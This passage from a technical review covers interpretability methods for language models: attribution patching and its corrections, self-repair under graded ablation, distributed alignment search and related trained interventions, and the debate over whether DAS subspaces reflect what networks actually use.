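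Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this suspicion by removing the normalisation layers from GPT-2. They replaced each layer's standard deviation with a fixed average, one layer at a time, while fine-tuning the model to adapt. The resulting GPT-2 Small predicted text only slightly worse than a copy that they fine-tuned for just as long with its normalisation intact. They then ran 480 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", and patched the residual stream before each layer with its value from a prompt with the names in a different order.

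Removing normalisation did not make attribution patching more accurate. The improvement averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Removal did cut the average error of direct logit attribution from 49% to zero, as it must, because this simpler method estimates each component's direct contribution to the output by treating the scale of the final normalisation as fixed. So the removal worked, and the errors of attribution patching in this model mostly have other causes. But fine-tuning may have strengthened other nonlinear parts to compensate, so the test does not quite rule out normalisation as a source of error in the original model.

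### How well the estimates have matched real patches

In an early comparison of gradient estimates with measured effects, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*) estimated the importance of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27).

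Syed and colleagues' conclusion that the estimates were about twice too large is doubtful, because scatter alone accounts for the best-fit line's slope of about one half (0.531). The R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and dividing a least-squares line's slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the two standard deviations. Here that ratio is 1.02, so the estimates and the measured effects varied by about the same amount. The estimates were too large for the outliers, however. When Syed and colleagues moved an edge's value gradually from one run to the other, the score rose quickly and then levelled off, so the gradient at the start overestimated the effect of the full change.

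Yet on two of three tasks, edges with high estimates matched the circuits that earlier studies had found by hand better than edges chosen by a much slower search with real patches. Rough estimates can be good enough to separate edges that matter a lot from edges that hardly matter.

The choice of score can also make the gradient useless. Syed and colleagues give the example of KL divergence, which measures how far the patched output distribution is from the original one. It is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so it is at its minimum on the unpatched run. The gradient there is zero, so the first-order estimate is zero for every component, regardless of the component's actual effect.

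Gradient estimates can be accurate on one model and inaccurate on another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They changed the instruction, for instance from "left" to "right", and patched the layers of the module that generates the movements. The gradient estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but at only 0.089 in π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.49).

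The worst errors in π0.5 came from reversed directions. In four layers the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive, but the measured effects were strongly negative. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the many layers between an early patch and the output. Both models have many layers, though, and the researchers scored both with the same squared-error loss, so neither depth nor the score explains why the estimates failed in only one model.

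### Gradients from further along the path

One remedy is to compute the gradient at several points between h and h + δ. The exact effect of the intervention is the average slope along the whole path times the distance:

F(h + δ) − F(h) = ḡᵀδ, where ḡ is the average of the gradient at h + tδ for t from 0 to 1

Integrated gradients approximates ḡ by dividing the path into S equal steps, computing the gradient with the state set to a point in each step, and averaging the S gradients. The estimate approaches ḡ as S increases, but each step requires its own forward and backward pass.

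The cheapest version has a single step and takes the gradient at the midpoint, h + ½δ. This is more accurate than it may look. If the slope changes at a steady rate, the midpoint slope is the average slope, so the estimate is exact for any quadratic score, and the error starts with third-order terms. In the attention example, though, the slope changes far from steadily, and the midpoint gradient captures only about half the drop in the weight:

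| Estimate of the change in the attention weight | Backward passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| gradient at the start | 1 | −0.003 |
| gradient at the midpoint | 1 | −0.45 |
| average of ten gradients | 10 | −0.88 |
| second-order correction, one step | 2 | −0.02 |
| second-order correction, five steps | 10 | −0.95 |
| measured change | none | −0.88 |

The result in the last row takes one forward pass with the patch in place. So if the component and the change are already known, running the patch takes less compute than averaging ten gradients and is more accurate.

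An averaged gradient gives a slope for every direction in the state at once. In the saturation example, averaging over ten equal steps from (3, 1) to (0, 0) replaces the zero in the gradient with 0.3, which approaches 1/3 as the number of steps grows. The averaged gradient (1/3, 0.2) correctly predicts that the score falls by 1 when h₁ is removed and by 0.2 when h₂ is removed. The bisector between this gradient and the state is about (0.91, 0.42), and ablating along it lowers the score by 1.12, compared with 0.42 for the direction chosen from the ordinary gradient and 1.21 for the best possible direction. The midpoint gradient would not have helped, because the score is still flat in h₁ at h₁ = 1.5. Averaging may work less well outside toy examples. The average is exact for replacing the whole state, but an ablation along one direction follows a different path, where the slopes may differ.

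### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang instead compute the neglected term ½δᵀHδ. The Hessian of a state with 896 numbers has about 800,000 entries, but the correction needs only its product with one vector. The steps are:

1. Run the model and backpropagate to get the gradient g, keeping the record of how the program computed it.
2. Form the single number gᵀδ and differentiate it with respect to the state. The result is Hδ.
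3. Take the dot product of δ with Hδ, halve it, and add it to the first-order estimate.

This leaves only R, which is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L is a bound on how fast the Hessian changes along the path. A longer version splits the path into K equal steps and applies the correction at the start of each. The bound then shrinks by a factor of K², while the cost grows in proportion to K. (The corresponding bound for the midpoint gradient is L‖δ‖³/24, a quarter of the bound for one corrected step, with one backward pass fewer. Zhang and Wang's comparison of six methods does not include it.)

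They tested the corrections on attention heads in 14 combinations of model and task. The error below is the average over the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. In the "names" task the model has to supply the right name, as in the Mary and John example, and in "years" it completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17".

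| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, 1 step | Second-order, 5 steps | Ten gradients averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

One step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases, by between 4% and 92%. The exception was Pythia-410M on names, where the error doubled. The patch there is so large that the curvature at the start poorly predicts the rest of the path. Five steps brought the error back below that of attribution patching.

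The results on factual prompts are harder to explain. Taking corrected steps and averaging gradients should both approach the measured effect as the number of steps grows. Yet five corrected steps and ten averaged gradients have nearly the same error, around 41% on Gemma-2-2B and around 64% on the smaller Pythia model. Both methods may miss sharp bends in the paths. But since they agree so closely with each other and not with the measurement, some of the error may well have a source other than curvature.

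A correction for every component would cost more than it saves. Each component has its own δ, so each needs its own extra backward pass, and a forward pass could have measured the effect outright. Zhang and Wang therefore suggest correcting only the doubtful ones, which they identify by the size of the correction relative to the first-order estimate:

|½δᵀHδ| / |gᵀδ|

In the attention example this ratio is 5, which is a clear warning, even though the correction recovers only about 2% of the missing change. For h₁ in the saturation example the ratio is 0/0 and gives no warning. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of the flagged components were that far off. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, and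 the correction moved it to 12th.

### Adding a few exact measurements

If a real patch costs no more than a correction, one can run a few patches and learn from them how the other estimates go wrong. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, do this with a budget of 256 patches per layer. They noticed that on a single prompt the errors of many components have the same sign, so one common shift can improve them all:

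1. Estimate the effect of every component with attribution patching.
2. Sort the components by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw a small sample evenly from the groups.
3. Patch the sampled components and subtract each estimate from the measured effect.
4. Add the median of these differences to the estimate of every component that remains unmeasured.
5. Spend the rest of the budget on patching the components with the largest estimates.

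The comparison method spends the same computing time on step 5 alone. With the shift, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than with this method on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, and 14% to 18% lower on the larger Qwen3-32B. The sample has to represent the typical component, though on Gemma a plain random draw worked about as well as the even one in step 2. When the researchers instead took the median from the components with the largest estimates, which they had measured anyway, the error on the names task in Gemma nearly doubled, because large estimates go wrong in a different way from typical ones.

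The gain is small for someone who only wants to find the most important components. Both methods identified almost all of the ten largest effects in Gemma, so the shift mainly improves the many small estimates. The new method still had lower error on Gemma than second-order corrections and integrated gradients at the settings the researchers tried, and it took one to three seconds per layer.

Measurements on earlier prompts can also be used to correct attribution patching. If it tends to misjudge an attention head by a similar amount on every prompt, one can measure the head's effect on a few prompts and add the average error to the head's average estimate on later prompts. For factual prompts, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with no patches on the new prompts. Using the average measured effect from the earlier prompts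 instead gave 6 to 15 times more error, since there were too few prompts for a good average.

On the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure made the averages 52% worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest selection bias as a likely reason. On each calibration prompt they measured the heads with the largest estimates, so many heads were measured only on prompts where their estimates were unusually large, and the error on those prompts may differ from the average error. Choosing the calibration measurements at random would avoid this, but would use more of them on heads that hardly matter.

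### Self-repair and the strength of an ablation

When researchers ablate a component, later components often compensate for part of the loss. This self-repair can make an important component look dispensable. Whether it also makes a gradient estimate inaccurate depends on how the compensation sets in.

Suppose a component contributes c to the score and a later one always subtracts 0.4c. The score is 0.6c and its slope is 0.6, so the first-order estimate for removing the component is exact, because the slope already includes the later component's response. Now suppose the later component does nothing while c is above 1, and adds 0.4(1 − c) when c is lower. At c = 1.5 the slope is 1 and the estimated fall is 1.5, but removing the component lowers the score by only 1.1. In both cases the loss is smaller than the component's own contribution of 1.5, so telling them apart requires ablating at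 several strengths rather than one.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran this test on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether short factual statements were true, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin between the right answer and the wrong one. They then set these neurons to

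a(λ) = m − ½λΔ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements and Δ is the partner's value minus the original. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its original value. At λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement it was, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's value, as in an interchange.

At each strength they measured the contributions of other directions that the chosen neurons can influence, 81 in all across the four models. A direction's contribution is the amount by which the margin falls when its value changes to the one it has on the partner statement, with the main neurons still at the altered setting. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, a straight line described the contributions well:

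E(λ) = b + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, and negative for 52 of those 68. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 *counterweights* because they oppose the main neurons, and do so less as the signal from those neurons weakens. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B reduced the margin by 2.1 in the unaltered model but increased it by 3.9 under the strongest interventions, well past λ = −1.

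A component that switches on only after damage would show a flat stretch followed by a rise. The researchers fitted their lines to the measurements at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and checked them at ½ and −½. The typical prediction was off by 9% of the direction's range, and adding a quadratic term made no noticeable difference. This suggests that the apparent repair is already happening in the undamaged model, where the counterweights constantly oppose the main neurons, and that ablation removes the signal they were opposing.

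If so, self-repair within this range doesn't make a gradient estimate inaccurate, because the slope already includes compensation that grows in proportion to the change. The curves level off beyond λ = −1, where a first-order estimate would be wrong.

The evidence is fairly narrow. It comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and the researchers chose the 81 directions because their weights raise or lower words such as "true" and "false". They also tested GPT-2 Small on the names task, where seven of the ten attention heads the intervention could reach followed a straight line, all seven as counterweights. Earlier work had attributed part of self-repair to normalisation, which rescales the other components after an ablation, but this rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked.

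The same scale measures the strength of an ordinary ablation. Setting a neuron to zero corresponds to λ = 2m/Δ. If the neuron's values on the two statements are 3 and −2, λ is −0.2, close to the neutral midpoint. If they are 5 and 4, λ is −9, far outside the values the neuron normally takes. An experiment that zeroes a neuron on many prompts therefore averages over very different strengths, including some at which neither the gradient nor the straight line applies.

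## How is a low-rank subspace selected by its measured effect?

Effect-maximising selection runs interventions at full size and keeps the subspace with the largest measured effect. Trying every subspace is impossible, so the method needs a way to get from one candidate to a better one.

### The optimisation problem

For interchange, with Δ = h_source − h, the problem is to

maximise E[F(h + PPᵀΔ) − F(h)] over all D × k matrices P with PᵀP = I, subject to S(P) ≤ ε

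E averages over pairs of inputs, and PᵀP = I means the columns of P are orthonormal. S(P) measures side effects, for example how much the same intervention changes the output on unrelated inputs, and ε is the largest value of S(P) the researcher will accept. Many methods subtract a penalty μS(P) from the objective instead of imposing a limit. For ablation, −PPᵀh replaces PPᵀΔ, and the aim is usually to reduce F.

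If the score were linear and there were no limit on side effects, the top k eigenvectors of the matrix M would solve this problem. A real network has no such formula, so the program adjusts P in small steps along the gradient of the patched model's score to increase that score.

The problem is not convex, so gradient ascent may not find the best P. One reason is that the allowed matrices do not form a convex set. For example, the midpoint between d and −d is the zero vector, which is not a direction. With a linear score, every local maximum would still be global, but the network's nonlinearity can create local maxima that are not.

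For the saturating score from the previous section, F = min(1, h₁) + 0.2h₂ at h = (3, 1), the fall in the score from ablating along d = (cos φ, sin φ) has two peaks. They are 1.21 at φ = 15° and 0.42 at φ = 54°, with a dip to 0.40 at 45° between them. A search that only moves uphill ends at the lower peak from any start between 45° and 144°. That range covers 55% of all directions, so three random starts would all end there about one time in six. The gradient criterion picks the direction of the lower peak, so such a search would never leave that peak if it started there. Researchers therefore restart the search from several random points and keep the best result.

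### Distributed alignment search

DAS applies this search to interchange. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, used an extended version on Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 numbers per state. The prompt states a price range and an amount, and the model should answer "Yes" if the amount is within the range. One hypothesis is that the model first works out whether the amount is above the lower limit, and then combines this with whether it is below the upper limit. To find a subspace that carries the first of these two facts, DAS proceeds as follows:

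1. Draw two inputs. Suppose the base has the range 2.50 to 7.50 and the amount 1.50, which is too low, and the source has the range 3.50 to 8.50 and the amount 9.50, which is too high. The right answer to both is "No".
2. Work out what the hypothesis predicts if only "above the lower limit" comes from the source. That is true in the source, and the base amount is below its upper limit, so the predicted answer is "Yes".
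3. Run the model on the source and store h_source at the chosen layer and position. Then run it on the base, replace h by h + PPᵀΔ at the same place, and let the run finish.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the patched model gives to the predicted answer.
5. Backpropagate the loss to P and adjust P to reduce it, keeping its columns orthonormal. The model's own weights stay fixed.
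6. Repeat for many pairs, then test the result on new ones.

In the movie-review example, the predicted answer is the source's answer. In the price example, it differs from the answers to both inputs, so an interchange that also carried over "above the upper limit" would produce "No" and increase the loss. Well-chosen pairs therefore already penalise some side effects.

Minimising the cross-entropy differs slightly from maximising the average effect. If there are only two possible answers and F is the log probability of the predicted one minus that of the other, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶠ). Raising F from −2.3 to 0.7 lowers the loss by 2.0, but raising it by another 3 lowers the loss by only 0.4. DAS therefore mainly optimises for pairs whose answer has not yet flipped, whereas a search for the largest average effect could keep raising F on pairs that have already flipped.

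Ordinary gradient steps would not keep the columns of P orthonormal. One remedy is to train a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, whose entries are otherwise free, and compute the matrix exponential R = exp(A). R is then always a rotation, and its first k columns serve as P. In two dimensions, for example, A has one free number t, and R is the rotation by t radians. Wu and colleagues trained a full 4,096 × 4,096 rotation this way, with 16.8 million entries. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained only the k columns of P, or about 524,000 numbers for k = 128.

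The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of test pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer. It has to be compared with a baseline, because on many pairs the model would give the predicted answer even without the patch. In the price task, a random rotation scored about 0.50 for the hypothesis above, while the trained subspace reached 0.90 at the best layer and position. Two rival hypotheses, including one in which the model compares the amount with the midpoint of the range, reached 0.70 and 0.72 against a baseline of about 0.60.

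The model's own accuracy also matters, since Alpaca answers only 85% of the prompts correctly. IIA can slightly exceed 85% because an interchange sometimes corrects a run that would have gone wrong.

### Learning the number of dimensions

Plain DAS requires choosing the number of dimensions, k, in advance. Trying every possible k for a state with 1,024 numbers would mean training 1,024 times. Boundless DAS, an extension by Wu and colleagues, trains k along with the rotation.

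After the rotation, the coordinates have an order, j = 1, 2, …, D. The obvious approach is to swap every coordinate up to a boundary b. But moving b from 100.2 to 100.4 would then change nothing, so the loss would have no slope in b and gradient descent could not adjust it. Boundless DAS instead swaps each coordinate by a fraction

mⱼ = sigmoid(j/β) · sigmoid((b − j)/β)

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the temperature β sets how gradual the boundary is. With b = 100 and β = 50, the interchange moves coordinate 50 by 53% of the way to its source value and coordinate 150 by 26%. Training lowers β from 50 to 0.1, and by then coordinate 99 moves all the way and coordinate 101 hardly at all. For testing, Wu and colleagues round the fractions to 0 or 1, which gives an ordinary interchange. (With several variables, each has its own stretch of coordinates between two boundaries.)

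The published loss doesn't reward a small subspace. The boundary presumably shrinks because swapping extra dimensions also changes information that should stay the same, which makes the predicted answer less likely. In successful runs, the boundary settled at 5% to 10% of the state, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions, though the subspace may not need that many. In unsuccessful runs, it shrank to zero.

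### Training other interventions

Interchange needs a source run every time, which is inconvenient for someone who wants to change how a model behaves. Wu, Arora and colleagues, in *ReFT*, replace the source with a trained function of the current state. Their method, low-rank linear subspace representation finetuning (LoReFT), changes h to

h + P(Wh + b − Pᵀh)

where W is a k × D matrix and b is a vector of k numbers. The bracket removes the state's current coordinates in the subspace and puts Wh + b in their place. Training adjusts P, W and b to raise the probability of the desired output, with the model's weights fixed.

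LoReFT includes ablation and steering as special cases. With W = 0 and b = 0, the formula becomes h − PPᵀh, which is ablation. With W = Pᵀ, it becomes h + Pb, which is steering by the vector Pb. LoReFT can remove, set or shift a coordinate, and the size of the change can depend on the input. One intervention has 2kD + k trainable numbers, or 65,544 for k = 8 and D = 4,096.

DiReFT, a variant of LoReFT that drops the orthonormality constraint and the subtraction, is faster to train. On eight commonsense tasks with LLaMA-7B, it averaged 79.0% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for LoReFT. Orthonormal columns therefore help task performance modestly but are not required for it. The training objective for both methods has no term for side effects. Both limit side effects by intervening only at a fixed number of positions at the start and end of the prompt.

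A search can also do without a target answer. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), usually abbreviated to MELBO, trains a steering vector v to change a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, the problem is to

maximise Σₜ ‖zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)‖² subject to ‖v‖ = r

where zₜ(v) is the later layer's state at token t when v steers an earlier layer. The length r has to be fixed, because otherwise the program could keep increasing the change by making v longer. For very small r, the difference zₜ(v) − zₜ(0) is about Jₜv, with Jₜ the Jacobian for token t, and the best v is the top right singular vector of these Jacobians stacked together. MELBO is the full-sized version of that calculation, in which v and −v no longer have equal effects.

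The author found that the vector length r has to fall in a middle range, since short vectors do nothing interesting and long ones produce gibberish. Random vectors of the same length as the trained ones mostly just changed the wording of the model's ordinary reply, and many trained vectors did no more than that. In one experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model, the author trained 32 vectors at right angles to each other and singled out only four as interesting. But a vector trained on one arithmetic prompt raised a smaller model's accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%.

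### Penalising changes on other inputs

When training pairs test only the intended change, the loss doesn't penalise unintended ones. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second loss to DAS. Suppose the subspace should carry a city's continent. Replacing its value in "Paris is in the continent of" with its value from a sentence about Tokyo should change the answer to "Asia", but the same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". Their multi-task version of DAS minimises the cross-entropy for the first kind of prompt plus the average cross-entropy for the second.

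They tested both versions on Llama2-7B with entities that did not appear in training:

| Method and entities | Intended attribute changed | Other attributes preserved |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, cities | 73.0% | 51.3% |
| DAS with penalty, cities | 57.1% | 89.8% |
| DAS, verbs | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| DAS with penalty, verbs | 8.8% | 90.2% |

For cities, the penalty reduced the intended effect somewhat and prevented most of the side effects. For verbs, with attributes such as past tense and pronunciation, it nearly eliminated the intended effect as well. A subspace that changes nothing has no side effects, so if two attributes share most of their dimensions, the sum of the losses can be lowest for a subspace that changes almost nothing. A different weight on the penalty, or a minimum for the intended effect, might avoid this.

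The same construction works for ablation:

minimise E_target[F(h − PPᵀh)] + μE_unrelated[KL(p‖p_P)]

The first average is the score after ablation, taken over the inputs where the behaviour should disappear. In the second, p is the original model's output distribution on an unrelated input and p_P is the distribution after ablation. Huang and colleagues also tested an adversarial probe, which trains an ablation to defeat a linear classifier on the states. Unlike this objective, the adversarial probe never runs the rest of the network, so it is a state-only rule.

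### Choosing from a finite pool

The simplest way to select by measured effect involves no training at all. One builds a list of candidate directions by some other rule, runs each and keeps the best. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, do this to compare five steering methods on behaviours such as refusal, hallucination and bias. For the method that ablates a difference of means, the procedure is:

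1. At every second layer between about 25% and 80% of the model's depth, compute the difference of means between prompts that show the behaviour and prompts that do not. In a 32-layer model this gives about nine candidates.
2. Ablate each candidate throughout the network, run the model on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and compute the KL divergence at the last token. Discard the candidate if the average is above 0.1.
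3. Run the remaining candidates on validation prompts and keep the one that changes the behaviour most.

For steering, the pool also includes integer strengths from −3 to 3, so nine layers give 54 candidates with a nonzero strength.

If the original model gives one token a probability of 0.90 and the altered model gives it 0.72, with the other tokens scaled up in proportion, the KL divergence from the original is 0.098, just within the limit. The limit applies to an average, so some prompts can change far more. The filter also checks only the last token of the prompt, which determines the first token of the response, and only for the kinds of instruction in the dataset.

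Still, Siu and colleagues found that side effects often more than doubled without the filter, although the effects on refusal and hallucination were also larger. Even with the filter, side effects on social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and on moral and political judgements averaged more than 10 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B. Siu and colleagues also tried dropping the filter and intervening only on prompts whose states resembled a stored example. For refusal, this was as effective as removing the filter alone, and side effects were close to those with the filter. It worked poorly for bias because the prompts were too similar to ordinary instructions.

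This method can only select directions that are already in the candidate pool. But choosing among nine or 54 candidates leaves little room for overfitting, and one can add candidates from other sources, including the top eigenvectors of M.

Choosing the layer and strength can require a sizeable search of its own. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, considered every layer and nine strengths for each of 20 concepts in three models. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so each concept has 720 combinations, and in each trial the model writes responses and another model grades them. They used an optimiser that learns from earlier trials and limited each run to 50 trials. It took 13.7 trials on average to come within 5% of the best score found in that run. For some concepts many neighbouring settings worked well, and for others the score dropped sharply with a small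 change in either setting. A researcher who tests only one layer and strength may therefore reject a good direction.

They could often narrow the search in advance. For each layer, they measured how closely the state differences from 500 contrasting examples agreed in direction at the end of the prompt, and kept the 15 layers with the most agreement. This cut the average number of trials to 8.2 and hardly changed the best score overall. But it noticeably lowered the best score for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100.

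### What the search costs

The Alpaca experiment shows how much more compute a trained subspace takes than a gradient. Wu and colleagues used 20,000 pairs and went through them three times. Each pass over a pair takes one forward pass for the source, one for the patched base and one backward pass. That makes 120,000 forward passes and 60,000 backward passes, grouped into about 940 updates of 64 pairs. (Storing the source states after the first round would save 40,000 forward passes.)

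The table compares this with the options that take less compute. The row for M assumes 100 pairs, each with one forward pass for the base, one for the source and one for the midpoint. The row for the pool assumes nine ablations, 200 prompts for the means, 100 validation prompts, 100 unrelated prompts and a score that depends only on the next token.

| Procedure | Numbers to train | Forward passes | Backward passes |
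|---|---|---|---|
| gradient on one prompt | none | 1 | 1 |
| matrix M at one site | none | 300 | 100 |
| pool of nine ablations | none | 2,100 | none |
| Boundless DAS, one run at one site | 16.8 million | 120,000 | 60,000 |
| Boundless DAS, three runs at one site | 16.8 million per run | 360,000 | 180,000 |

One run of the search took about an hour and a half on a single A100 graphics processor. The search has to be repeated for each layer and position, whereas a single backward pass gives the gradient at all of them. All the experiments together took roughly two weeks on 16 processors.

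Training only k columns takes less computation per step but the same number of passes through the network. Huang and colleagues needed about 50 seconds per 1,000 pairs at k = 128 on a slower processor. At that rate, 60,000 pairs would take about 50 minutes.

### How the search can fail

Gradient descent can stop at a local optimum, so Wu and colleagues ran each experiment from three random seeds and reported the best result, which inflates it slightly. With 1,000 test pairs, an IIA near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.011, so if three equally good runs are ranked on those pairs, the best will look about 0.01 better than it is. Choosing the seed on separate pairs removes this bias.

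A low score after several restarts is still weak evidence that no good subspace exists. Wu and colleagues make this point, adding that the model might represent a variable nonlinearly or that nobody may have tried the right hypothesis. Running the interchange along the top eigenvectors of M on the same pairs takes little compute and can reveal a failed search. If these eigenvectors do better on the training objective than the trained subspace of the same rank, the search has stopped short of the optimum.

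Overfitting is a greater danger with few pairs. For any P, the patched state lies on the sphere that has the base state and the source state at opposite ends of a diameter, because

PPᵀΔ = ½Δ + ½(2PPᵀ − I)Δ

and multiplying by 2PPᵀ − I changes a vector's direction but not its length. With a single pair, even a rank-1 search can reach any point on this sphere. In a state with 4,096 numbers, some of those points will probably produce the desired answer whether or not the direction means anything for other inputs. Each additional pair has its own sphere, and the same P has to find a good point on all of them.

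Even 20,000 pairs do not rule it out. Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a copy of LLaMA-7B with random weights, which cannot do the price task. The IIA ranged from 0% to 69% across token positions, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. The search had found subspaces that pushed the output towards "yes" and "no" without separating the two, and the search could do the same with "dog" and "give". The IIA fell to 0% on altered prompts and on another random model.

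The subspaces from the real model passed the same checks. One that Wu and colleagues trained with the range 5.49 to 8.49 scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51. Others kept nearly all their accuracy when irrelevant sentences preceded the prompt, or when the model had to output "True" and "False" instead.

How much overfitting a test reveals depends on which data are held out. In Huang and colleagues' tests on physical objects, the DAS subspaces changed the intended attribute 65% of the time when only the wording was new, but 38% of the time when only the objects were new. So a researcher claiming that a subspace carries colour in general should test it on objects that were not in the training pairs.

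The starting point can also determine which of several good subspaces the search returns. MELBO relies on this to find a variety of behaviours, but someone looking for the subspace that carries a particular variable would want different seeds to agree. Since different columns can span the same subspace, the comparison should use the overlap between subspaces P and Q,

tr(PPᵀQQᵀ)/k

which is 1 if they are the same and about k/D if they are unrelated. For k = 128 and D = 4,096, unrelated subspaces would overlap by about 0.03. If several seeds reach a similar IIA with overlaps far below 1, the score alone can't determine which subspace to report.

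## Does a larger measured effect show what the network itself uses?

DAS searches for a subspace whose interchange produces the desired answer, so the subspaces it returns tend to have large measured effects. But an interchange can also change the output by creating a state that no ordinary input would produce, so a large effect doesn't establish that the network stores the variable in that subspace and uses it.

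### A direction with a dormant part

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, start from two conditions that must hold for an interchange along d to change the output. The state's value along d must differ between the two runs, and the later layers must respond to changes along d. One part of d can meet the first condition while a different part meets the second.

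Let u be a unit vector along which the state varies with the input, but to which the later layers do not respond. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction *causally disconnected*. Let z be a unit vector at right angles to u, to which the later layers would respond, but along which the state is the same in both runs. They call this direction *dormant*. An interchange along u or along z alone does nothing. Now combine them:

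d = (u + z)/√2

The two runs differ along d by (uᵀΔ)/√2, where Δ is the source state minus the base state. The interchange adds that amount of d to the base state, and this addition includes ½(uᵀΔ)z. The difference along u therefore moves the state along z, and the later layers respond to that change.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first coordinate is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always zero, and the third carries the input to the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Replacing the third coordinate with its source value changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. An interchange along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives the state (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. But the third coordinate still has its base value,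 and the second is now 2, which no input can produce.

The main experiment uses GPT-2 Small and the names task. The base sentence is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the source sentence changes "Mary and John" to "John and Mary". The right answer to both is "Mary". Earlier work found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record in the last token's state whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to attend to the other name. If only this position information changes, the later heads should attend to the wrong name and the model should answer "John".

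Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another among the 3,072 hidden neurons of layer 8's feed-forward block. The block lies between the two groups of heads, but earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task. The block's output has only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden neurons don't affect anything later. In the table, a fall of 100% means the model's preference for "Mary" has, on average, disappeared.

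| What the interchange replaces | Fall in the margin of "Mary" over "John" | Answers changed to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| all hidden neurons of the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| the whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same, without the part the name-attending heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

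In the feed-forward block, the DAS direction removed almost half the margin, while replacing every neuron slightly increased it. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of its effect, as one would expect if it worked by activating a dormant direction. The test sentences had new names, objects and templates, so overfitting to particular sentences is not a good explanation. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They saw the same pattern in the larger GPT2-XL when they made it complete facts wrongly, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

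The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient of the difference in the later heads' attention to the two names, and the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it. Makelov and colleagues therefore accept it as a faithful representation of the position information.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check can reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the three-coordinate network, (0, 0, 1) is the obvious faithful direction. But the output does not respond to movement along (0, −1, 2), since 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. So (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only the remainder in the interchange formula raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of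 5, which removes 80% of the effect.

However, the loss comes from the length of the vector. An interchange along a direction needs a unit vector, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45. Rescaling it to unit length removes the loss, since an interchange along (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales both parts, but they expect this to increase the loss.

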